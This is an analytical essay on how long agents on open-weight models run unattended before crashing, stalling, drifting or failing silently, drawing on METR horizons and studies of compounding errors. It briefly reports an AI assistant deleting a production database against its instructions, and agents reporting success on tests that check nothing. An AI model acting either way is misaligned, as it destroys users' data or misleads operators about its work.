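# How long agents on open-weight models can run unattended before failing

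## What counts as running unattended, and what counts as failing

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. An agent is a language model running in a loop: the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. People can run an agent built on an open-weight model on their own machines, where no company can correct it or switch it off. How long it keeps doing useful work depends partly on engineering and partly on what one measures, since an agent may run for a week and produce nothing, or finish in twenty minutes a job that would take a programmer an afternoon.

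### The loop and the program around it

Suppose an operator has a Python program of about 600 lines that cleans up address lists. The operator tells an agent to port it to Go, write tests, and check that both versions give identical output on a folder of sample files. The agent starts at six in the evening, and the operator goes home.

At each turn, the model receives a long text containing the instruction, a list of the tools it may use, and a record of everything that has happened so far. It responds with an action, such as a request to read the Python file. A tool then reads the file and adds the contents to the end of the record. Each such turn is a step. Writing the first Go file is another step, and so is running the compiler and getting back eleven error messages. A job of this size might take a few dozen steps or a few hundred.

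The model only turns text into more text. The harness (some writers say scaffold) is an ordinary program that does everything else, including running the loop, supplying the tools, storing notes and restarting the agent after a fault. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, reports a recurring finding that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. So when an agent goes wrong during a long run, the model is only one possible cause.

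The harness also manages the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Compiler output and test logs are long, and by step 150 the record of the port may no longer fit. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the older part of the record with a summary so that the run can continue. The summary always omits some details. If the agent found at step 20 that the Python program accepts an empty postcode, and the summary leaves that out, the Go code written at step 200 may well reject one.

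A large context window is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a long run. Chen and colleagues treat task length, context window size and the persistence of information across steps or sessions as independent properties. A harness that summarises aggressively can let a model with a small window work through a long task, at some risk to correctness. A model with a very large window may still start every session without any information from earlier ones.

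A run is unattended if no human corrects, approves or redirects the agent between start and end. Automatic tests are allowed, and so is a harness that restarts the agent by itself. A run no longer counts as unattended if someone types a reminder to the agent partway through or clicks "approve" before each file deletion. A report of a thirty-hour run is hard to interpret without knowing how often someone intervened.

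### Four lengths

Run time is how long the agent keeps working by the clock, and the number of steps is how many times it goes through its loop. The two are only loosely related, because one step may take a second and the next, if it starts a big test suite, an hour. Run time also depends on the machine. On hardware half as fast, the agent would run for nearly twice as long on the same task, with the same steps and the same result.

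The time horizon, the measure people most often misread, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements that the evaluation nonprofit METR updates from time to time, describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed, though it relies on estimates for some tasks. It runs the agent six times on every task, with limits on time and text, then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%, and the calculation does not use how long the agent itself took.

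METR's staff say that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can act autonomously. They add that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a software port that would take a programmer four hours might take an agent far less. A four-hour horizon would mean roughly even odds of success on tasks of that size, but would tell the operator very little about whether the agent will still be working sensibly after several hours unattended.

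According to a note from METR (2026), the time horizon is the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace at a 50% success rate, and a horizon of X hours does not mean that people can hand the agent every task shorter than X. Some tasks, where errors are serious and hard to spot, need success rates of 98% or more before they are worth automating. Horizons also vary greatly with the kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

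The 50% is an average across tasks, and an agent's success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, a closed model with a horizon of a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who wants one job done repeatedly may therefore find that the agent gets it right every time, or that it always fails.

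Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In this analysis, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

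An agent with a one-hour horizon could in principle run for a month if its work consists of short, separate jobs. METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split up, so it counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The port is a small-scale example, because a wrong decision about postcodes in the first file breaks tests later. Cleaning 1,000 unrelated address lists is not a long task, even if it takes the agent three weeks.

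Simulated time is the time that passes inside a test environment. An agent described as having "run a business for a year" may have managed a simulated shop through a year of trading days in one afternoon. The simulated year shows how many rounds of decisions and consequences the agent went through, but not whether the server, harness and disk would have kept working for twelve real months.

### Ways for a run to end badly

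The plainest failure is a crash. The process stops because, for example, the machine runs out of memory or the model produces a tool call that the harness can't parse. Crashes are easy to notice, and a harness that keeps good notes can often pick up where the agent left off. Professional evaluators have to deal with them too. The thousand or so runs in one of METR's evaluations should take about a day, but the staff often have to restart things because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing.

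An agent has stalled when it keeps acting or waiting without making progress. For example, it may edit a function, see the test fail, undo the edit, see the test fail again, and then repeat the first edit. It may also run a command that requires confirmation before overwriting a file, and wait indefinitely because nobody is there to confirm.

Drift is a gradual departure from the assigned goal or its constraints while the agent keeps working. During the port, the agent tidies the structure, then adds an option the Python program never had, and by morning the Go program is well made but its output no longer matches. The agent has lost what Chen and colleagues call coherence, which means that an agent's actions stay consistent with a single evolving picture of the goal and the plan.

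A silent failure is a wrong result that raises no error and that the agent reports as success. For example, the agent correctly reports that all 40 tests pass, but the tests compare the Go program with itself. This is probably the worst of the four failures in an unattended run, because nothing prompts the operator to look. It isn't unusual either. OpenAI's research agents, which run on closed models, often need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

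All of these except the crash leave the process running. Suppose an agent starts at six in the evening, has a correct port by seven, spends the night improving it, and breaks the handling of accented names at three. At eight the next morning the run time is fourteen hours, but only the first hour was useful, and the operator would have done better to stop the run at seven. Another run might crash four times, restart each time, and deliver exactly what the operator asked for. Run time can be read from a log, but somebody has to check the work to find out how long the agent stayed useful.

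The severity of failures matters as well as their frequency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated attempts, whether it withstands faults and small changes in its surroundings, whether its stated confidence predicts its failures, and how much harm the failures do. An average success rate shows none of these. It gives the same score to an agent that always fails on the same tasks, which an operator can plan around, and to one that fails at random. It also counts a formatting slip the same as a deleted file, even though restarting the agent won't bring the file back. In one of the paper's examples, the AI assistant of the coding company Replit deleted a production database although its instructions forbade that.

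### What changes when the weights are open

A closed model runs on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and every step of every agent passes through them. The developer can log the traffic, filter it, close the account or retire the model. With an open-weight model on the operator's own hardware, no such channel exists. The operator picks the harness, the server and the safeguards, and may pick no safeguards at all. The developer cannot see the agent and cannot suspend it, and a corrected version of the model reaches the running copy only if the operator installs it. (If the operator rents the model from a hosting company, that company can still pull the plug.)

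"Unattended" can mean that the operator is away, that the model's developer isn't monitoring the agent, or both. When an agent on a closed model runs overnight, its operator is away but the developer may still be monitoring it, whereas neither is watching a self-hosted agent.

When operators run an open-weight model themselves, no suspended account or withdrawn model can interrupt the work. But they take over engineering that a developer would otherwise do, and the quality of that engineering affects the results, so agents with identical weights can last for quite different lengths of time. When METR tests open models, it has to look for a provider whose inference (the running of the model) is stable and correct, which implies that some providers' inference isn't.

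Much of what researchers know about long tasks comes from closed models, which operators cannot download. METR's update log shows that it measured several open-weight models during 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, but every model it added between December 2025 and May 2026 is closed.

### Two claims about current agents

One view is that current agents collapse without human correction. Its supporters can cite METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which observed that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills any single step requires. That observation is old for this field, but Rabanser and colleagues have since tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a reply to the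 excitement over METR's chart in May 2026, objected that a 50% success threshold does not address reliable performance at all.

The other view is that unattended operation is already practical for narrow, repetitive tasks. Its supporters can accept all of the above and still point out, as Rabanser and colleagues do, that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its own limits. They can add that 1,000 short jobs never require the agent to keep a long series of decisions consistent.

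Figures from closed models partly support both views. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring is among the narrowest and most repetitive kinds of research work, so this gap is what we would expect if the second view is right. But at 79%, roughly one monitoring job in five still goes wrong, and whether that is practical depends on how much harm a missed alarm does. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), points to a similar divide. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),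 models keep improving where a program can check the answer but remain weaker where the work needs judgment; for example, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

The first claim needs to be more precise before we can test it against evidence. Per-step reliability is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones were. The hazard rate is the probability that a run fails at the next step, given that it has not failed yet. If the hazard rate stays constant, long runs fail more often only because they contain more steps, and "collapse" is too strong a word. If the hazard rate rises during a run and drops again when a person steps in, the strong form of the claim is right. A low success rate on hard tasks doesn't distinguish the two cases, but records of when long runs of dependent work first went wrong would.

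Evidence for the second claim should include a log covering weeks of real jobs, a count of every human intervention, and an independent check on a sample of the results, including those the agent reported as successes. Deployments that their operators abandoned should be counted too. The required success rate may be very high. At 50 jobs a day, a 98% success rate still leaves one bad result a day on average. Nobody has a general measurement of success rates that high. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty tasks.

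Both claims could be true, since one concerns long chains of dependent steps and the other short jobs. But real jobs are rarely as separate as METR's maths problems. An agent that cleans address lists for three weeks may keep notes, reuse its own scripts and fill a disk, and a mistake in the notes on day two is still there on day twenty. If the harness wipes everything between jobs, the three weeks consist of 1,000 independent jobs; otherwise, they are closer to one long task.

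## How small errors add up over many steps

The simplest model of a chain of dependent steps, such as a software port, has one parameter, the per-step reliability r. It assumes that r is the same at every step and that the agent never repairs a mistake, so one wrong step makes the whole run fail.

The chance of getting two steps right is then r × r, and the chance of getting H steps right is r^H. To find the length at which a run is as likely to fail as to succeed, set r^H equal to 1/2 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives H ln r = −ln 2, or

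H = ln 2 / (−ln r).

With r = 0.99, −ln r is 0.01005 and ln 2 is 0.693, so the halfway point comes after 69 steps. With r = 0.999, it comes after 693. If the port from Python to Go takes 200 steps, an agent with r = 0.99 finishes it correctly 13% of the time and an agent with r = 0.999 82% of the time, although the two would look almost the same to someone grading single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this that tests of short tasks can make progress look slow while the number of steps models can complete is growing fast. The effect is large only when r is close to 1. Raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the halfway point from about 3 steps to about 7.

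For a success rate s other than one half, the formula is H = ln s / ln r. At r = 0.99, the agent's chance of success stays above 80% for 22 steps but is already down to 99% after one. An operator who wants a 1,000-step run to succeed 99% of the time needs r = 0.99999, which means one unrepaired mistake per 100,000 steps.

### Constant, rising and falling hazards

In this model the hazard rate is 1 − r at every step, so an agent that has completed 300 steps without failing is exactly as likely to fail at the next one as an agent that has just started.

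The hazard could also rise during a run, for instance because the context fills up with old test logs or the notes pick up errors. Or it could fall, perhaps because most failures happen in the first few steps, when the agent misreads the instruction or finds that it lacks a tool, and the runs that get past this point are fairly safe. If the hazard rises, restarting the agent every hundred steps from good notes should help. If it falls, each restart sends the agent back through the steps where it is most likely to fail. If it is constant, restarts make no difference.

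The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying machine wear and patient survival, covers all three cases. Under this curve, the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1.

### Ord's half-life and the replies to it

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied this reasoning to METR's measurements, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If so, METR's 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting one day's work right would have a 25% chance of getting two days' work right.

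Ord drew these curves over METR's plots for six agents. Without a formal test, he judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's own curve, which has two adjustable parameters rather than one. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did better than his curve predicts. About half of them succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but more than 20% succeeded on those.

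If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon should be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times the 80% horizon, however good the agent is. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives ratios of four to six. On a Weibull curve, ratios of four and six correspond to k values of about 0.8 and 0.6. Both are below 1, the value for a constant hazard, so the hazard seems to fall as a task goes on.

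In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption that an agent's hazard rate, its risk of failing at each moment, stays constant during a task. Another analyst had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that the shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as the task continues. k was typically around 0.6 for models and 0.37 for people. Ord also warned about estimates at high success rates. The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the measurements about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, is one-twentieth of that given by METR's curve.

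But a large ratio can also arise when the hazard doesn't fall within any task, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task in a test, with a half-life of 20 minutes on half the tasks and 500 minutes on the other half. Pooling them gives an 80% horizon of about 14 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 69, a ratio of five. The pooled hazard falls because the agent fails the hard tasks early, and the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy kind. This doesn't help an operator running one particular job, because an agent three hours into a hard job is as likely to fail in the next minute as it was at the start.

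Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out that when the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon, METR's curve could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards, or from tasks whose hazards rise. Better measurements of the curve wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the same curve fits all of them. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard and varied the difficulty between tasks. A Weibull fit returned a k of 0.53, which a reader would take for a steeply falling hazard.

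METR runs each task several times, so Zhao compared how often pairs of runs both succeeded with how often single runs succeeded on longer tasks. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind, since both require two hours of work without a failure. If the hazard rises as a run goes on, the single two-hour run is less likely to succeed, and if the hazard falls, it is more likely to.

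No model showed evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, the comparison pointed to a rising one. In the newer release the same was true of nine of the ten strongest models, but of none of them once Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had actually timed people. The analysis also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which nobody can verify from these data. And even a clear result could mean only that long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest. (Zhao is the sole author, and credits AI assistants with much of the derivation and code, though Zhao reports having checked the proofs and results.)

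Zhao's analysis removes the main evidence that the hazard rate falls as a run goes on, and provides only weak evidence that it rises. Learning more will require observing what happens inside the runs.

### Mittal's nine models

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), by Mittal, an engineer at Microsoft, analyses 10,664 runs by nine models, six of them open-weight, on four kinds of artificial task whose correct answers a program can compute. In three of these tasks, the model receives a stream of operations and must keep account balances, track a variable among distractors, or edit a short string. In the fourth, the hidden chain, the agent must reach a target a fixed number of hops away. It can't plan the route in advance because each hop becomes visible only when it calls a tool to inspect the previous one.

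These are the shares of runs that succeeded on the hidden chain:

| Model | Weights | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops | 16 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | open | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | open | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | open | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | open | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | open | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
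| DeepSeek-V3 | open | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | closed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | closed | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | closed | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Seven of the nine models always succeed with two hops (in the text, Mittal describes eight as at or near the ceiling), but none succeeds in more than one run in three with sixteen hops. Qwen2.5-72B succeeds in every run with two or four hops, so a team that tested it only on chains of those lengths would not have seen it fail.

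Every figure in the table is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per cell. With 15 runs, a measured 13% is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 38%. Chance could therefore explain some of the odder rows, such as the one where Qwen2.5-7B seems to improve from 7% to 33% as the chain gets longer.

Across all four kinds of task, Mittal compared three curves for how success declines with task length: geometric (the r^H of the simple model), a sudden threshold, and a straight line. The geometric curve fitted best for 28 of the 36 model-task pairs. This is decent support for compounding, but the comparison included only two alternatives, and neither was a curve whose hazard rises or falls smoothly.

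On the hidden chain, the larger open models don't follow the geometric shape well. If they did, doubling the length would square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B reached the target in 87% of runs with eight hops, which predicts about 76% with sixteen, but its actual rate was 13%. Llama-3.3-70B had a predicted rate of 45% and never reached the target. Even with only 15 runs, chance is unlikely to explain shortfalls this large. These models seem to do well up to a certain length and then fail abruptly, so r^H fitted to their short runs would have greatly overestimated their success on longer ones. Badly formatted output may contribute to this. In 21% of runs across the study, the model produced at least one turn that the harness could not parse as a valid action, and this became more common as chains got longer.

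Mittal also reports that the hazard rises within a run, citing a drop in average step accuracy from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But accuracy can fall during a run even if the hazard stays constant. The hazard concerns only runs that have not failed yet, whereas the average for the last third includes steps that come after a mistake. If an agent gets an account balance wrong at step 5 and carries it forward, a grader may mark every later balance wrong too. Mittal finds that agents rarely recover from an error, which makes this explanation more likely.

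The projection at the end of the paper is more puzzling. Mittal gives a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and uses the geometric law to project success rates of 0.42 at 8 steps, 0.36 at 15, 0.33 at 20, 0.30 at 30 and 0.24 at 100. But under that law, the success rate at 8 steps would be 0.61^8, or about 0.02. It would fall to one half before the second step and be practically zero at 100 steps.

Averaging over pairs of model and task with very different values of r could explain the gap. If we raise each pair's r to the power H before averaging, the pairs with a high r keep the average up long after the others have fallen to almost zero. Suppose 26% of the pairs have an r of 0.999, 22% have 0.95 and 52% have 0.27. Their mean r is 0.61, and the averaged success rates at Mittal's five lengths are 0.40, 0.36, 0.33, 0.30 and 0.24. These rates are so close to the published ones that Mittal probably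 did something similar, which someone could check using the public raw data.

If so, few actual agents have a success rate near the 24% average at a hundred steps. In the example, about a quarter of the pairs succeed nine times in ten at that length, and the rest almost never do. METR's curve can mislead in the same way, because a mixture of steep and flat curves looks like a gentle decline. An operator would do better to measure r for the specific model and job.

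The models are also old, mostly from 2024, and none of the six open ones is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Mittal writes that collapse at a sufficiently long horizon is a mathematical certainty. That follows for any r below 1 if errors are never repaired, but "sufficiently long" might mean 16 steps or 160,000.

### Models that see their own mistakes

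Sinha and colleagues had looked for a cause of rising hazards a year earlier. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main test, made an error within 15 turns in more than half its runs. A constant r would have to be about 0.955 to produce that, well below the near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. Accuracy still fell over the run when the researchers scored each turn by whether the model updated its own previous total correctly, so that an inherited mistake did not count again.

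One possible reason was the growing length of the text, and another was the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, from none upwards, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Every model did worse as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

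Larger models did better over long histories without errors, but earlier errors still lowered their accuracy. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, three open-weight models with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 on an error-free history and got worse as the researchers added errors. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, presumably because the words and the dictionary were still in the context and they could work out the total afresh. Agents on real jobs often can't do that. For example, an agent that deleted or overwrote a file at step 40 can't recompute its contents at step 100.

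Reasoning also let models complete longer chains of additions within a single answer. At 80% accuracy, the open model DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 additions, whereas DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, couldn't get past six. GPT-5, a closed model, managed 2,176, or about one error in 10,000 additions. These tests didn't involve actions with tools, but they show that Mittal's figures might be far from what newer models can do.

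*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) confirms the basic effect and casts some doubt on the escape from it. The paper tested 11 closed and open-weight models on eight reasoning tasks and found that putting failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. New attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. The effect remained even when the model was told that the earlier attempt was wrong, or successfully verified this for itself. One possible reason the running total gave a different result is that a failed proof or calculation contains a plausible approach for the model to reuse, while a wrong total does not.

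In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, on 400-step runs of a bookkeeping task. At each step the model had to copy a code, add two numbers, increase a counter by one and say whether it had seen the code before. It never got the counter wrong in 8,000 steps, and errors in copying and adding stayed at roughly 0.4% per step. The error rate for judging whether a code was new rose from 0.19% before step 200 to 1.1% after it. Part of this rise came from harder questions, because the longest gaps between repeats were placed late in the run. The rest came from the model mistaking new codes for repeats, which happened once in the first half of the runs and 39 times in the second.

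A single r for a whole run therefore combines several reliabilities, and the worst of them may matter only after a few hundred steps. An agent could write correct Go code at every step and still, late in the run, port a function it has already ported.

At around step 100, Serval also planted an error by adding ten to the counter in the model's previous answer. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and did not correct it.

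*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) raises a problem with applying such results to real agents. In the earlier tests of self-conditioning, the mistake exists only in the text, but when an agent writes a faulty file, the mistake is both in the record and on the disk. Deleting it from the record should help if self-conditioning is the whole problem, but it leaves the agent with a faulty file and no trace of how it got there. As the title indicates, this can do more harm than good.

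No one seems to have directly repeated Sinha and colleagues' experiment on the open models of 2026 yet, with reasoning on and real tools. The nearest recent evidence on long chains comes from closed models, so it serves only as a comparison. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test in which models write programs that simulate three-dimensional scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-stage scenes was roughly one-fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's own coding harness. So current models still do worse on longer tasks, but how quickly they decline depends on the harness as well as the weights.

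### Number of steps or length of text

Each step adds text to the context, so the number of steps and the context length grow together in an ordinary run. Mittal tried to separate their effects on the three streaming tasks. In the normal condition, the model received one operation per turn and kept the full history. In the second, it received the same operations over the same number of turns, but the harness cut the history to a short window and a carried-over state. In the third, it received all the operations at once.

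Success fell fastest with the shortened history. Each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 in that condition, compared with 0.44 in the normal condition and 0.40 with everything in one turn. The last two don't differ significantly. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, not the length of context, and warns operators against cutting the history to save money.

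The warning is sensible, but the conclusion is too strong. Shortening a history can also remove information the model may need, and this experiment doesn't separate any benefit of shorter text from any harm caused by the missing information. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite when they kept only the most recent turns. Their models lasted longer, and shorter windows worked better, because the next sum requires only the latest total and dropping old turns also removed old mistakes.

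In other tests, longer context by itself made agents fail more often. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a longer history, although the information they needed was still in the context. In Serval's runs, the counter that had never failed before failed in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text preceded every step. A harness should drop irrelevant and mistaken material rather than the oldest material, though this is harder to do.

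### Errors that the agent repairs

All of this assumes that any mistake ends the run, but many don't. When the Go compiler returns eleven error messages, the agent fixes the errors and continues. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that, in a comparison of failed runs, a newer closed model was much better than GPT-4 at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them. If agents notice and repair most of their errors, one can't use r^H to calculate the length of a run from the rate of mistakes.

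The model still holds despite this objection if r counts only mistakes the agent doesn't repair. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps and repairs 90% of them before they do any damage. Then r is 0.1%, the same as if the agent made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none, and the halfway point moves from 69 steps to 693.

How many errors an agent repairs depends heavily on whether something outside the model reveals them. A compiler catches a missing bracket, but it can't detect that the Python program accepted empty postcodes. In Serval's experiment with the wrong counter, none of the 20 runs recovered unaided, but all 20 recovered within two steps when a reminder of the correct value came before each message. Chen and colleagues' survey likewise reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside information. When Sinha and colleagues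 told models to check their previous total at every turn, the Gemma3 models did better at first but ran out of context sooner because the checks took up so much text. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself.

Mistakes also get harder to find as the record of a run grows. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge individual steps in an agent's run. On the longest quarter of the runs, their ability to identify the first wrong step fell more than their ability to judge single steps, and smaller open models generally declined more than frontier ones. If an agent's ability to find its own mistakes declines in the same way, the hazard will rise during a run even if the agent keeps making mistakes at the same rate. If 1% of steps contain a mistake, a drop in the share repaired from 90% to 50% would raise the rate of lasting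 errors from 0.1% to 0.5% per step.

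## How success falls as tasks get longer

Running totals and hidden chains each isolate one cause of failure. In a real job all the causes act together, so an operator learns more from how agents do on real jobs of different lengths. METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of this kind, but those for open-weight models stop in November 2025.

### METR's figures for open models

The last column of this table gives the longest 50% horizon of any closed model released by the end of the same month.

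| Open-weight model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Best closed model, 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 2 min | 25 s | 19 min (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 min | 56 s | 22 min (o1-preview) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 18 min | 4 min | 41 min (o1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 32 min | 4 min | 1 h 34 min (o3) |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 45 min | 7 min | 2 h 18 min (GPT-5) |
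| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 58 min | 12 min | 4 h 49 min (Claude Opus 4.5) |

These figures come from Wikipedia's article *METR*, which takes them from METR's site and may contain errors. A commenter on *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, gives Kimi K2 Thinking's 80% horizon as 15 minutes instead of 12.

Either way, the best of the six models had only a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person an hour. It could succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes or less, and a four-hour port is far outside that range. From DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2 Thinking, the 50% horizon doubled about every six and a half months. The horizon of the best closed models doubled about every four months over the same period, so it went from about twice as long as that of the open models to five times as long.

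METR's written evaluations of the earlier models had similar results. *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) rated V3 level with the older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months before V3. *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) found the first R1 only marginally better than V3 and roughly level with the frontier of September 2024. According to a summary reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR judged in June 2025 that the mid-2025 DeepSeek models were about as capable as the frontier models of late 2024.

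The horizons are much less precise than they look. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model with nearly the same horizon as Kimi K2 Thinking, METR estimates 56 minutes, with an interval from 28 to 94. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so solving one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of those 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning jobs, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on such tasks without making the model better at much else.

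All six figures also come from METR's old set of 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR moved to a set of 228, with twice as many tasks of eight hours or more. On the new set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. METR re-measured 14 of its 33 models, none of them open (its reasons for leaving models out include distance from the frontier). Comparing Kimi K2 Thinking's 58 minutes with a closed model's horizon on the new set would therefore mix results from two tests.

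louismegatron, in *louismegatron's shortform*, argues that the gap matters less than it seems, because an open model can simply try a task twice and still cost less. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so two attempts at even odds give 75%. But attempts at the same task aren't independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and a second try would not have helped on those. The operator also needs some way to tell which attempt succeeded.

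The newest open model in METR's log of time horizons is Kimi K2 Thinking, although the log's last entry is from May 2026. METR also lists its longer risk assessments in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The latest assessment listed there is of Claude Opus 5.5, from late September 2026, but the latest to cover open models is the DeepSeek and Qwen report of June 2025.

### An estimate for Kimi K3

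Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and METR does not seem to have published a horizon for it. One can roughly estimate it by working out how many months open models trail closed ones, then looking up the horizons closed models had that many months before K3's release.

*How far behind are open models* measures the lag with 17 benchmarks and about 110 data points. It sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, so each of those thresholds counts as a lag of 4.3 months. The lag was 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on benchmarks with private ones. It was smallest around January 2025 and has grown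 since.

The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that some developers of open models train on test questions or very similar material. The lag on real work may be longer still. But evaluators with private questions often have to use outside hosting companies to run open models, and faulty hosting can make a model look weaker than it is. That would exaggerate the lag, mostly on private benchmarks.

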